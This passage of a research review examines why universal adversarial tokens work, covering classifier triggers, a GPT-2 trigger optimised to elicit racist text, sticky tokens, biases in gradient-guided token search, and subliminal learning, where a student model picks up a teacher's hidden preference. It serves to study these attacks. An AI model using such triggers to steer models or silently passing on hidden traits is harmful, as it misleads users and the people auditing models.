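If labels were the whole cause, triggers should transfer equally well between all models trained on the same labelled data. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, provides a test using three kinds of small classifier: a convolutional network (CNN), a network that processes words in order (LSTM), and a single layer of self-attention. Some used word vectors from GloVe or FastText, which assign each word a fixed vector learned from unlabelled text. Others used vectors from the transformer BERT, which depend on context, or had no pre-trained vectors. Classifier training left the pre-trained vectors unchanged, so the labels could not influence them.

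The choice of embeddings made a large difference to the self-attention classifier. The figures show how often triggers of up to three words produced the chosen wrong label:

| Pre-trained embeddings | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| GloVe | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| FastText | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| BERT | 16% | 10% | 0% |

Li and colleagues then tested triggers made for one classifier on other classifiers. The next table shows the results for triggers made for an LSTM and used on a CNN. A value of 100% means a trigger worked as well as one made for the CNN itself. The first figure in each cell is for Yelp reviews and the second is for film reviews.

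| Embeddings of the LSTM | CNN with FastText | CNN with GloVe | CNN with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 80% / 100% | 0% / 91% | 8% / 4% |
| GloVe | 7% / 100% | 31% / 96% | 8% / 4% |
| BERT | 10% / 10% | 18% / 1% | 67% / 116% |

On Yelp, triggers transferred best between classifiers with the same embeddings. All the classifiers had learned from the same labels, so labels alone cannot explain the difference. On film reviews, however, triggers also transferred almost fully between GloVe and FastText classifiers, although different training methods produced the two sets of vectors. Those classifiers shared the labelled reviews and whatever similarities exist between two tables of English word vectors.

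Both the labelled data and pre-training could tie a word to a label, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose a word $t$ adds $w_y \cdot e_t$ to the score of label $y$. The labelled data determine $w_y$, and pre-training determines the embedding $e_t$. If negative reviews often contain "dull" and "tedious", $w_{\text{neg}}$ will point towards the embeddings of those words. Any other word with a similar pre-trained embedding then also raises the negative score, even if it never appears in a negative review.

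The trigger words give mixed support to label association. Many trigger words for the LSTM and CNN appeared almost entirely in the target class. For example, 11 of the 12 occurrences of "Lawrence" in the film reviews were in that class, as were 2,035 of the 2,108 occurrences of "inedible" in the Yelp reviews. "Inedible" is poor evidence of an anomaly, because a reader who saw it would reasonably expect a negative review. Li and colleagues tried to exclude such words, but their filter evidently missed some.

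The self-attention classifier's triggers included "mess", which had only 1 of its 30 occurrences in the target class, and "pleasurable", which had none of its 4 there. Both words are associated with the opposite label, so label association predicts the wrong effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention makes a model depend less on associations between words and labels, because it represents each word in context. Their CNN keeps only each filter's strongest response in the text, so one word can determine the result regardless of the words around it. The conclusion about self-attention may not extend beyond their single-layer classifier, since Gardner and colleagues found that these associations do influence full transformers.

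Researchers have also not settled how much the embeddings matter for adversarial changes in general. According to Li and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2021) studied changes made for one text at a time and concluded the opposite, that the type of network affects transfer more than the embeddings do.

### Triggers near the texts they produce

The training text of a model that generates text ties words to topics rather than to a fixed set of labels. Subhash and colleagues propose that a trigger for such a model behaves like a vector located among the texts the trigger was optimised to produce. The model would then continue an apparently meaningless trigger as if it were a passage on the same topic as those texts.

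They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model with a trigger that Wallace and colleagues had optimised to produce racist text. They assembled ten groups of sentences:

- four variants of the trigger
- the racist text used to optimise it
- other racist text
- seven groups written by ChatGPT, including random English sentences, positive sentences about several ethnic and religious groups, and sentences about climate change

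For each sentence, Subhash and colleagues averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over all tokens into one 768-entry vector. They then reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors. In three dimensions, the trigger variants formed a tight cluster with both groups of racist text. The trigger was also closest to those groups on average with up to 250 dimensions, across several distance measures and a range of UMAP settings.

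The use of UMAP weakens this evidence because it can make clusters look tighter and more separate than they are, and the distances between clusters in its output can be misleading. Subhash and colleagues also tried PCA and t-SNE but chose UMAP because it gave the most useful picture. They acknowledge that any dimensionality reduction may be incomplete. Comparing the original 768-entry vectors, after subtracting their mean, would avoid these distortions.

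ChatGPT wrote the harmless sentences but not the racist text used for optimisation, so differences in style, as well as subject, could contribute to the separation between the groups. The four trigger variants are nearly identical, so they count as little more than one example.

Two other triggers, one for flat-Earth claims and one for anti-vaccination claims, also lay close to the texts they were optimised to produce. But they were also close to texts that argued the opposite, and GPT-2 sometimes continued them with sentences that supported vaccination or rejected a flat Earth. These triggers seem to capture a topic but not a position on it. Both contain topic words, such as "earth" and "vaccinated", which could explain their location without any special adversarial mechanism.

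The first trigger was much closer to racist text than to positive sentences about the same groups of people, so it may capture more than a topic. Three triggers are too few to tell which case is typical. Topic words are not always enough, because the first trigger's one meaningful word did not have the same effect alone, and only 6 of the 24 orders of its four words produced coherent racist text.

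### Predictive patterns in images

Research on images offers a broader version of the label-association account. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial patterns exploit real regularities in the training data. They define a feature $f$ as any number computed from an image $x$. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it remains so after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the image:

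$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Standard training does not discourage a model from using such a feature, because it improves accuracy on ordinary images.

To show that non-robust features are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a class at random, altered the image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified unaltered images well, so the small changes must have contained information about the real classes.

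Each of these changes was made for a single image. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with universal patterns. They trained two ten-class networks, one on images that had each been changed individually and the other on images changed with universal patterns. The first reached 74.5% accuracy on normal images and the second 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy generally fell as more images had to share a pattern, to 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256. The universal patterns also transferred less well to other networks.

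Yet the universal patterns were easier for people to interpret. When enlarged, they contained shapes resembling birds, dogs' heads or the outlines of cars. When Park and colleagues tested parts of the patterns separately, the most recognisable parts had the strongest effect. The patterns also still partly worked after being shifted, whereas changes made for single images lost their effect when moved by more than eight pixels.

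A pattern that must work on every image apparently cannot use subtle signals that depend on the image, so it can use only a few crude, recognisable ones. "Nobody" may be a similarly crude signal in text that people also understand. But if universal patterns contain so little predictive information, associations in the data may only partly explain why they work.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful ones from features that are pure accidents of the dataset. In SNLI, "nobody" resembles the first kind and "tv" the second. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds "adversarial bugs", which use no predictive feature and result from blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples arise this way. A token that works because of a bug should rarely transfer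 to a separately trained model, even one trained on the same data.

### Meaningless strings and models without labels

Label association cannot directly explain a string that never occurs in the labelled data. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a sentiment classifier that builds its word vectors from characters. One made-up string of two letters and two symbols cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. The vectors of these strings might resemble those of words associated with the wrong label, but Wallace and colleagues did not test this. They also published no PMI values for their real-word sentiment triggers, so their strongest evidence for label association comes from a single dataset.

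Arockiaraj and colleagues attribute nonsensical multi-word triggers to a search that changes each token separately. This could explain why the words don't form a sentence, but each word would still need some property that makes it effective.

The account fits sticky tokens even less well. In contrastive training, the correct answer for each text is its partner, which changes from text to text, so "lucrarea" could not be tied to a single answer. Some embedding models do learn from labelled pairs, but a label that marks two texts as similar or different does not set a fixed target similarity of about 0.8. The account also doesn't fit under-trained tokens, because a word that hardly occurs in the training data cannot have a strong association with anything there. It is more plausible for reward models, whose preference for certain words may come from the human choices used to train them.

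Image research suggests that the shortcuts a model learns can depend on how it is trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from classifiers trained with labels and used them to train models in three ways that need no labels, including contrastive learning. The features were useful for training with labels but hardly worked for the other three methods, while robust features worked almost as well as normal images in all of them. Adversarial changes also rarely transferred between models trained in different ways. If text models behave similarly, a word that flips a classifier's label should usually have no special effect on an embedding model trained without those labels.

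## How much does the search method decide which tokens are found?

Wallace and colleagues found most of their reported triggers with a gradient-guided search, which runs the model on only a small part of the vocabulary. The tokens it returns could therefore share a property because the search favors it, even if the property does not make a token more effective.

### Why longer vectors rank higher

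To measure the effect of a replacement token exactly, researchers have to run the model with that token in place. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at every step is slow, so a gradient-guided search first estimates the effects. If the current token has the vector $e_{\text{old}}$, a candidate has the vector $e_{\text{new}}$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the current token, the estimated change in the loss is

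$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to detect glitch tokens, but replaces the loss with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Since $e_{\text{old}}$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on the dot product $g \cdot e_{\text{new}}$. A longer vector in the same direction therefore gets a larger estimate.

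Suppose vectors have two entries, the current token is at $(0, 0)$, and the true loss at $(x, y)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$. The loss there is 0.5 and the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the estimate depends only on a candidate's $x$-coordinate.

| Candidate | Vector | Length | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
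| B | (1, 0) | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2.8 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

B is the best choice, but C ranks first because its vector is long. C points 45 degrees away from the best direction and would make the loss five times as high.

In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, even a modest difference in vector length can affect which tokens the search shortlists. If the candidates' vectors point in random directions relative to the gradient, their estimates roughly follow a bell curve whose width is proportional to the vectors' length. When the search shortlists the top 1%, a token whose vector is 50% longer than the others then has about a 6% chance of making the shortlist, compared with about 1% for the others.

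The search then runs the model on tokens from the shortlist and keeps the one with the lowest true loss, which would eliminate C. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding inputs that strongly activate chosen parts of a network, points out that the method assumes the gradient predicts the effect of a swap. The final check catches tokens whose effect the gradient overestimates, but it cannot recover an effective token that missed the shortlist. A biased ranking can therefore skew which effective tokens the search finds, but it cannot make a useless token look effective.

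Rare tokens can have long vectors in models that share one embedding table between input and output, and short ones in models with separate tables, so the same search could favor rare tokens in one model and overlook them in another. No published study appears to have compared the vector lengths of the tokens these searches find with those of the rest of the vocabulary.

### Errors in the estimate

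The formula treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only close to the current token. Wu and colleagues therefore rank only the 32 nearest tokens. When they enlarged this neighborhood, their tool generally found fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 it tested. They attribute this to less accurate estimates. However, glitch tokens tend to cluster, so staying close to one could help find others even if the estimates were no more accurate there.

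In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025), researchers found a more direct failure when searching for pairs of tokens with a chosen degree of similarity inside a model. In the earlier layers, the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss, which the researchers compare to taking too large a step. They solved the problem by excluding the tokens with too large a predicted effect, which an ordinary search would try first.

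A search can use the gradient without favoring long vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a search that moves the current vector a short way down the gradient, then ranks tokens by their distance from the new point. In the example above, a step of size 1 leads to $(1, 0)$, so B ranks first, A second and C last. This ranking may have a different bias. Tokens near the center of the vocabulary are close to many points, so they could come up too often, as hubs do.

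### Scoring every token

Testing the whole vocabulary avoids these problems. Christian and colleagues scored every token as a one-word answer, so a token's vector length could not affect whether they tested it. Scoring every token also shows how unusual the top-scoring tokens are, which a search that returns only those tokens cannot do. For the "greatest thing" question, the scores in all ten reward models were skewed, with most tokens scoring low and a few much higher than average.

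However, scoring every candidate is practical only for single tokens. A vocabulary of 256,000 entries allows about 66 billion two-token sequences, and each further token multiplies the number by 256,000. Christian and colleagues therefore used a gradient-guided search for longer answers. They report similar biases in those answers, but the search could have missed better sequences.

Results for single tokens may not hold for sequences, because a token may work only next to certain others. Chen and colleagues' survey of sticky tokens also avoids gradients, but the way it shortlists tokens can still affect which ones it finds. Such selection effects are less of a problem for the strongest results on label association, because Wallace and colleagues chose words such as "tv" from counts in the training data, without using the model's gradients.

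### Prompts that imitate ordinary ones

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) is the most detailed study of what a gradient-guided search returns. It uses a method from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023). The method starts with an ordinary prompt, has the model write many continuations, and searches for a different prompt that makes the same continuations likely. The prompt it finds usually looks like nonsense.

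These prompts show which tokens the search tends to select. They are not universal adversarial tokens, because each one replaces the whole input and imitates a single ordinary prompt.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang used 17 open models with up to three billion parameters and one model they trained on stories simple enough for a three-year-old to understand. They kept words whole in that model's vocabulary of 46,137 entries so that they could interpret the results without guessing what fragments meant. After discarding poor imitations, they had 2,043 optimised prompts for their own model and between 532 and 1,156 for each of the others.

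To measure how much each token matters, they removed it and checked how much less likely the continuations became. For a prompt $p$ and the same prompt without token $i$, written $p_{-i}$, the influence score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_j \mid p) - \log P(d_j \mid p_{-i})\big]$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the continuations. In most prompts, one token had far more influence than the rest. In the models without chat training, this token was most often a punctuation mark.

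One of the ordinary prompts was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Removing its full stop gives a score of 14.80, compared with 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played". The optimised version also ends in a full stop, which scores 16.23, meaning that removing it makes a typical continuation about 11 million times less likely. The next-highest scores in that version are 2.75 and 0.74.

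Much of this effect is probably grammatical, because the continuations follow a finished sentence and would start mid-sentence without the full stop. Ordinary prompts show the same concentration of influence, so the search does not seem to cause it.

The 2023 study by Melamed and colleagues seemed to show the opposite. They replaced individual tokens with a symbol for unknown words and found that optimised prompts depended on most of their tokens, more so than ordinary prompts did. But they tested only the first six positions, so in longer prompts they did not test the final punctuation mark.

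### Fillers and the last token

In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues independently found that the last token matters most. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia, and analysed 208 of them for Pythia-6.9B. They found similar results in five other models.

Rakotonirina and colleagues first removed every token they could without changing the continuation, which was about 20% of them. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the removed tokens but 24.1% of those that remained. The researchers attribute the unnecessary tokens to the fixed length of the prompt, since the search has to fill all ten positions even if fewer would do.

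They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. Of the tokens tested, 76.4% had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303 but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had very many. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens fillers, meaning that a token has to be there but many unrelated ones can take its place. Other tokens had only a few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

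The last token of the optimised prompts was almost impossible to remove or replace. Most pairs of neighboring tokens within these prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in ordinary text. The search therefore seems to select a last token that leads naturally into the desired output.

Ordinary prompts again behave similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove an average of 61% of the tokens in these prompts without changing the continuation, though the prompts were about four times as long. The last token also mattered most in ordinary prompts.

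These results are consistent with *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), which found that removing or replacing a single random token broke over 70% of its optimised prompts. If only about one token in five is unnecessary, removing one at random should break about 80% of prompts. Most tokens in an optimised prompt contribute something, but the choice of filler token is largely arbitrary, so an unusual filler is poor evidence that unusual tokens are powerful.

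### Would random tokens look just as rare?

Melamed, McCabe and Huang also compared the prompts with the training text of their own model and of Pythia-1.4B. In both cases, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the ordinary ones. They also calculated the normalised entropy of the tokens, which measures how evenly a collection of tokens is spread over $V$ different entries:

$$\frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log V}$$

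Here $p_i$ is the share of token $i$ in the collection. The value is 1 if all tokens are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. In the story model, it was 0.90 for the optimised prompts and 0.71 for the ordinary ones. In Pythia, it was 0.93 for the optimised prompts and 0.80 for the ordinary ones.

They suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and therefore give a stronger signal during the search. But ordinary text repeats a small number of words very often, so even tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would look rare compared with it.

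A simple calculation, which is not part of their study, shows how large this effect is. By Zipf's law, the frequency of a word in running text is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the share of running text made up of the 1,000 most common tokens is

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{50{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{7.49}{11.40} \approx 66\%$$

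These tokens make up only 2% of the vocabulary. The table compares running text with tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and with an even mixture of the two.

| | Running text | Even mixture | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the 1,000 most common tokens | 66% | 34% | 2% |
| Median frequency rank | 168 | about 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

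A typical random token is thus about 150 times rarer than a typical token in running text, even though nobody chose it for its effect. In the story model, the optimised prompts have nearly the same entropy as the mixture, so they would look much as they do if about half of their tokens were arbitrary. The comparison is rougher for Pythia because its ordinary prompts already have a higher entropy than Zipf's law predicts.

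Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not compare the rarity of their prompts with that of random tokens in the main text or the appendix. They use random prompts only to test whether a classifier can recognise optimised prompts from activity inside the network. Their result therefore does not yet show that rare tokens are more powerful than others.

Cherepanova and Zou do include random tokens in a related comparison. For Llama 2 7B, they report an entropy of 12.06 for ordinary prompts, 13.08 for optimised prompts and 13.35 for random tokens, so the optimised prompts are much closer to random tokens than to ordinary language. They describe the measure as the uncertainty about a token given the one before it. In a sample of a few hundred short prompts, that value would be close to zero for random tokens, because most tokens occur only once or twice. The figures fit much better with the ordinary entropy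 of the tokens, which ignores the preceding token.

Their searches started from a row of exclamation marks rather than a random prompt, so the search itself must have introduced the rare tokens in the results. They may appear because they work better, or because many tokens work equally well and most tokens in any vocabulary are rare.

Under-training is an unlikely explanation for Pythia in particular, because the larger Pythia model that Land and Bartolo tested had far too few under-trained tokens to account for a general shift towards rare tokens. Pythia also has separate input and output embedding tables, which should make under-trained tokens rank lower.

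In their 2023 study, Melamed and colleagues tested more directly whether the search needs strange tokens. They excluded about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary because those tokens did not occur in a collection of English texts. The resulting prompts imitated the original prompt better than those from the unrestricted search in 56 of 100 comparisons, which is not a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the search did not need the excluded tokens. The remaining 17,000 tokens still included many uncommon ones, so moderately rare tokens could have an advantage that this test did not detect.

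The starting point made a larger difference. When Melamed and colleagues started the search from a prompt suggested by GPT-4 instead of arbitrary tokens, it produced a better imitation in 90 of 100 comparisons. Searches from arbitrary tokens had therefore usually stopped well short of the best available prompt, and another run might have returned quite different tokens.

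## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Most of the evidence on universal tokens is correlational, and several explanations predict the same correlations. Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time could tell these explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts for six such experiments. Most entries are inferences from how the explanations work, and a dash means no clear prediction.

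| Account | Remove the mean | Match tokens by frequency | Change the optimiser | Block attention to the token | Edit the training data | Score the whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Effect weakens | Closeness to the axis still differs | Effect weakens if the direction does | Part of the effect remains | — | Same tokens |
| Optimiser and objective | Effect weakens | No difference left | Effect weakens | — | Effect changes with the token's count | Same tokens |
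| Frequency | — | No difference left | Little change | — | Effect changes with the token's count | Same tokens |
| Attention dominance | Little change | Attention still differs | — | Effect disappears | — | Same tokens |
| Label association | Little change | Ties to labels still differ | Little change | Effect weakens | Effect follows the labels | Same tokens |
| Search bias | — | No difference left if lengths also match | — | — | — | Other tokens rank highest |

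Changing the optimiser can separate the frequency account from the optimiser account, because a token that never occurs in the text stays untrained as an input under any optimiser. Matching tokens by frequency leaves the two accounts confounded, because the size of Adam's steps depends on frequency.

Blocking attention to an added word also does little to tell the explanations apart in many classifiers. These classifiers read only the final vector of a special token, and the added word can affect that vector only through attention, so blocking attention would remove the word's effect whatever its cause.

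Some of the explanations are parts of one causal chain. Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens, which shifts the embedding table, and this shift may contribute to the direction that text embeddings share. Attention could come later in the chain, as the way a token moves a text's embedding along that direction. Evidence for one part of the chain therefore does not count against another. Search bias affects which tokens researchers find, so it can accompany any of the other causes.

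Removing the mean is informative for similarity scores but not for next-token predictions, because softmax ignores a component that all output vectors share. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) prove in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that subtracting the mean output vector leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged. They subtract it after every training step to keep the logits from growing too large.

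### Train twin models with different optimisers

To test whether Adam's unequal steps produce sticky tokens, researchers could train pairs of language models from the same random initial weights on the same text. In each pair, one model would use standard Adam for its token embeddings and the other would use Coupled Adam, which almost eliminated the shift of the embedding table when Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested it. They would then turn both models into embedding models with identical contrastive training and run the sticky-token detector on each.

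The models should use one embedding table for both input and output, because with separate tables the shift arises mainly in the output table, which an embedding model discards.

A third group of models could use standard Adam but subtract the mean embedding from every row of the table after each step. If the inputs and outputs share a table, this also changes the inputs, so it can affect the rest of the network. If sticky tokens become rarer in both altered groups, the shift itself matters. If they become rarer only under Coupled Adam, the unequal steps matter in some other way, perhaps through the length of rare tokens' vectors.

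The main control is for variation between random seeds. Two models trained with the same optimiser but different seeds may also have different sticky tokens, so the twins would have to differ more than those two models do. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained three models per optimiser at each small scale, which is barely enough. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. With five models per optimiser, there are 252 ways to divide them, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.004.

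If only one twin has a shifted table but both have the same sticky tokens, the optimiser account fails for sticky tokens. The shared-direction account fails if a twin's text embeddings lose their shared direction but its tokens stay sticky. The target $u$ may differ between twins, so the detector should also record how tightly each token bunches the similarities together.

### Compare universal tokens with matched ones

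Chen and colleagues compared sticky tokens with randomly chosen ones, which may also differ in frequency, vector length and grammatical role. A better experiment would compare each sticky token with five ordinary tokens that match it on all three. Researchers would then check how the sticky token still differs, for example in the attention it receives or in how close its vector lies to the axis.

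Matching tokens on frequency alone is not enough. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the embeddings of the 100 most common words settle significantly faster than those of the next 100. Function words such as "the" also settle faster than words such as "cat". Function words are generally more common, so the study does not show which property is responsible.

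Experiments need to match tokens on vector length separately from frequency, because length does not simply rise or fall with frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots length against frequency for OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. In a table shared by input and output embeddings, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased, so a rare token and a very common one can have equally long vectors. Bernas and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent tokens had shorter vectors, which fits this curve only above about 10,000 occurrences. In a separate input table, most lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0, so matching them would make little difference.

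Each set has one sticky token and five counterparts, so by chance the sticky token should receive the most attention in one set out of six. Across 21 sets, that would happen in 3.5 sets on average, and in seven or more about 5% of the time. A result near 3.5 would count against attention dominance.

Matching also hides the influence of whatever researchers match on. To test the frequency account, they would first check whether sticky tokens are unusually rare or common compared with the whole vocabulary. If they aren't, frequency is an unlikely cause. If they are, but nothing distinguishes them from the ordinary tokens they are matched with, the other accounts lose support. Researchers should also repeat the analysis without matching for length, since length may be one of the links between rarity and stickiness. Control symbols need a separate analysis because they have no ordinary counterparts.

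### How much could 21 tokens show?

Suppose that 2% of a vocabulary is under-trained and that a model has 21 sticky tokens, as Sentence-T5-base does. By chance, 0.42 of them should be under-trained. If researchers found four, the probability of at least that many by chance would be

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{21}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{21-k} \approx 0.0007$$

The Poisson approximation for rare events gives 0.0009. The assumed 2% share is high compared with Land and Bartolo's counts, and a lower share would make four matches even less likely.

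Such a result would be strong evidence of a link but would leave 17 of the 21 sticky tokens unexplained. In a vocabulary of 32,100, about 642 tokens would be under-trained. Only four of those (0.6%) would be sticky, but that is more than 11 times the rate among the other tokens (0.05%).

Failing to find a link would be less informative. The next table shows the probability of detecting one at the 5% significance level if the true share of under-trained tokens among sticky ones were 10% or 20%.

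| Sticky tokens | Under-trained ones expected by chance | Number needed for significance | Chance of detecting a 10% share | Chance of detecting a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.42 | 3 | 35% | 82% |
| 103 | 2.06 | 6 | 95% | over 99% |

With 21 tokens, researchers would miss a fivefold increase about two times in three. The 103 sticky tokens of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct would make a much better test. Pooling several models would also help, but related models don't count as independent evidence because they often share sticky tokens.

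### Exchange two tokens' vectors

Swapping the embeddings of "lucrarea" and "and" in a trained embedding model would reveal nothing new. The network receives only a token's vector, so it would process a text containing "and" exactly as it used to process the same text with "lucrarea", and the effect would necessarily move to "and".

The exchange becomes informative if training continues afterwards. Researchers could take a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, build an embedding model from it, and confirm that one token is sticky and another is not. They would then swap the two tokens' vectors in the checkpoint, along with Adam's running averages for those vectors, continue pretraining on the original text, and build another embedding model. Control runs would continue without a swap, or with a swap between two ordinary tokens.

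If the original token becomes sticky again, its place in the training text recreates the effect, which counts against the explanation that its starting vector was an accident. If the effect stays with the moved vector, that counts against explanations based on the token's place in the text. The two tokens should be about equally common, since a rare token might keep its new vector simply because training seldom changes it. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* suggests that training completely reshapes the vectors of common words but leaves traces of the random starting values in rare ones.

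Without such an experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of a token's embedding from the effect of how the token appears in the training data. In *Probability Signature* (2025), tokens such as "/a", "/b" and "/c" had very similar embeddings, and similar tokens followed them in the training text. The exception was "/e", which never occurred in that text.

For a classifier, researchers could swap "tv" and "boat" in every labelled training example, leave the pre-trained vectors unchanged, and retrain. If "boat" now triggers the answer "contradicts", the effect comes from the labelled data. If "tv" still does, it comes from pretraining.

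Some published experiments have replaced input vectors in trained models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced typos into math problems for Llama 3.1 8B, then replaced an average of 2.95 embeddings per problem with similar ones from the correct text. This recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. The study used only 100 problems, so the final accuracy of 42% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The replacements also partly corrected the typos, so the result does not show that particular vectors are harmful in every text.

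Tang and colleagues' method of splitting a glitch token differently could be applied to "lucrarea". If every split remained sticky, the cause would be the string itself or its meaning, not its single vocabulary entry. Researchers who try many splits should choose them with one set of prompts and confirm them with a separate set, as Tang and colleagues did. Otherwise the best split may succeed only by luck.

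### Token entanglement in the output table

The most thorough causal tests of single tokens come from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from text that never mentions them. In the original example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls.

One proposed explanation is token entanglement. A vocabulary has far more tokens than each output vector has entries, so many of these vectors must share directions. If training moves the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the score of token $i$ changes by $e_i \cdot \Delta h$, where $e_i$ is the token's output vector. A change that raises one token's score therefore also raises the scores of tokens with similar output vectors.

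Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers to favor a single token, such as "seven". Students then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one. The students' probability for the excluded token nevertheless rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 in Pythia-410M and 0.62 in a small Qwen model. Madl then altered the suspected cause in Pythia:

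| Change | Probability of the excluded token |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| Its output vector made perpendicular to those of its closest neighbors | below 0.001 |
| Its output vector made perpendicular to an equal number of random directions | unchanged |
| Its 5, 20 or 100 closest neighbors also excluded from training | 0.33, 0.21, 0.03 |
| The same numbers of random tokens of matching frequency excluded | 0.49 each time |

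The effects of the first two changes held across five differently trained teachers, but Madl tested the exclusion of neighbors in only one run. Making a vector perpendicular to its neighbors also shortens it, and the shorter length alone could lower the token's score. Madl therefore replaced only the token's output vector in the trained student, trying 27 others whose similarity to the neighbors was known in advance. Training had tended to raise the score more for vectors that were more similar to the neighbors (a rank correlation of 0.73). The swap is informative even after training because the student's training had not used the excluded token's output vector.

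A single direction explained about 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose. Madl concludes that two apparently competing accounts, a shift in one direction and entanglement between output vectors, describe the same mechanism. In embedding models, the shared-direction and attention explanations could also describe the same mechanism.

These experiments concern which token a model produces, not the effect of adding a token to a text. Entanglement also explains only part of subliminal learning. When Madl used number sequences, a setup closer to the original experiment, the probability of the excluded digit rose only to 0.017. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that training only the input embeddings strengthened subliminal learning, while training only the output table had no comparable effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*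 (2026) found that the effect depended on the fixed markers around each chat message. Switching on the student's newly trained weights only at those markers recreated the effect, and switching them on everywhere except the markers removed it.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) shows that similar vectors are weak evidence of influence. Velmurugan prompted Llama 3.1 with the statement that it loved a certain number, then asked for its favorite animal. The correlation between the similarity of two output vectors and the animal's score was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

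Velmurugan tested influence directly by copying the vector at the answer position from one number's prompt into another's. The coefficient is near 1 if the final answer follows the copied vector and near 0 if it does not. Halfway through the network, it was 0.038 in the smaller model and 0.773 in the larger. Copying from randomly reassigned prompts had almost no effect. Early on, this control exposed a fault in the first method of analysis.

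The same technique could show how a sticky token acts. Researchers would run the model on a sentence with "lucrarea" added, run it again with "and" added instead, and swap token vectors between the two runs just before the model averages them. If swapping the vectors of the sentence's own words transfers most of the effect, "lucrarea" acts by changing those vectors through attention. If swapping the vectors of the added tokens transfers most of the effect, "lucrarea" acts through its own share of the average.

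### Retrain with a token's data changed

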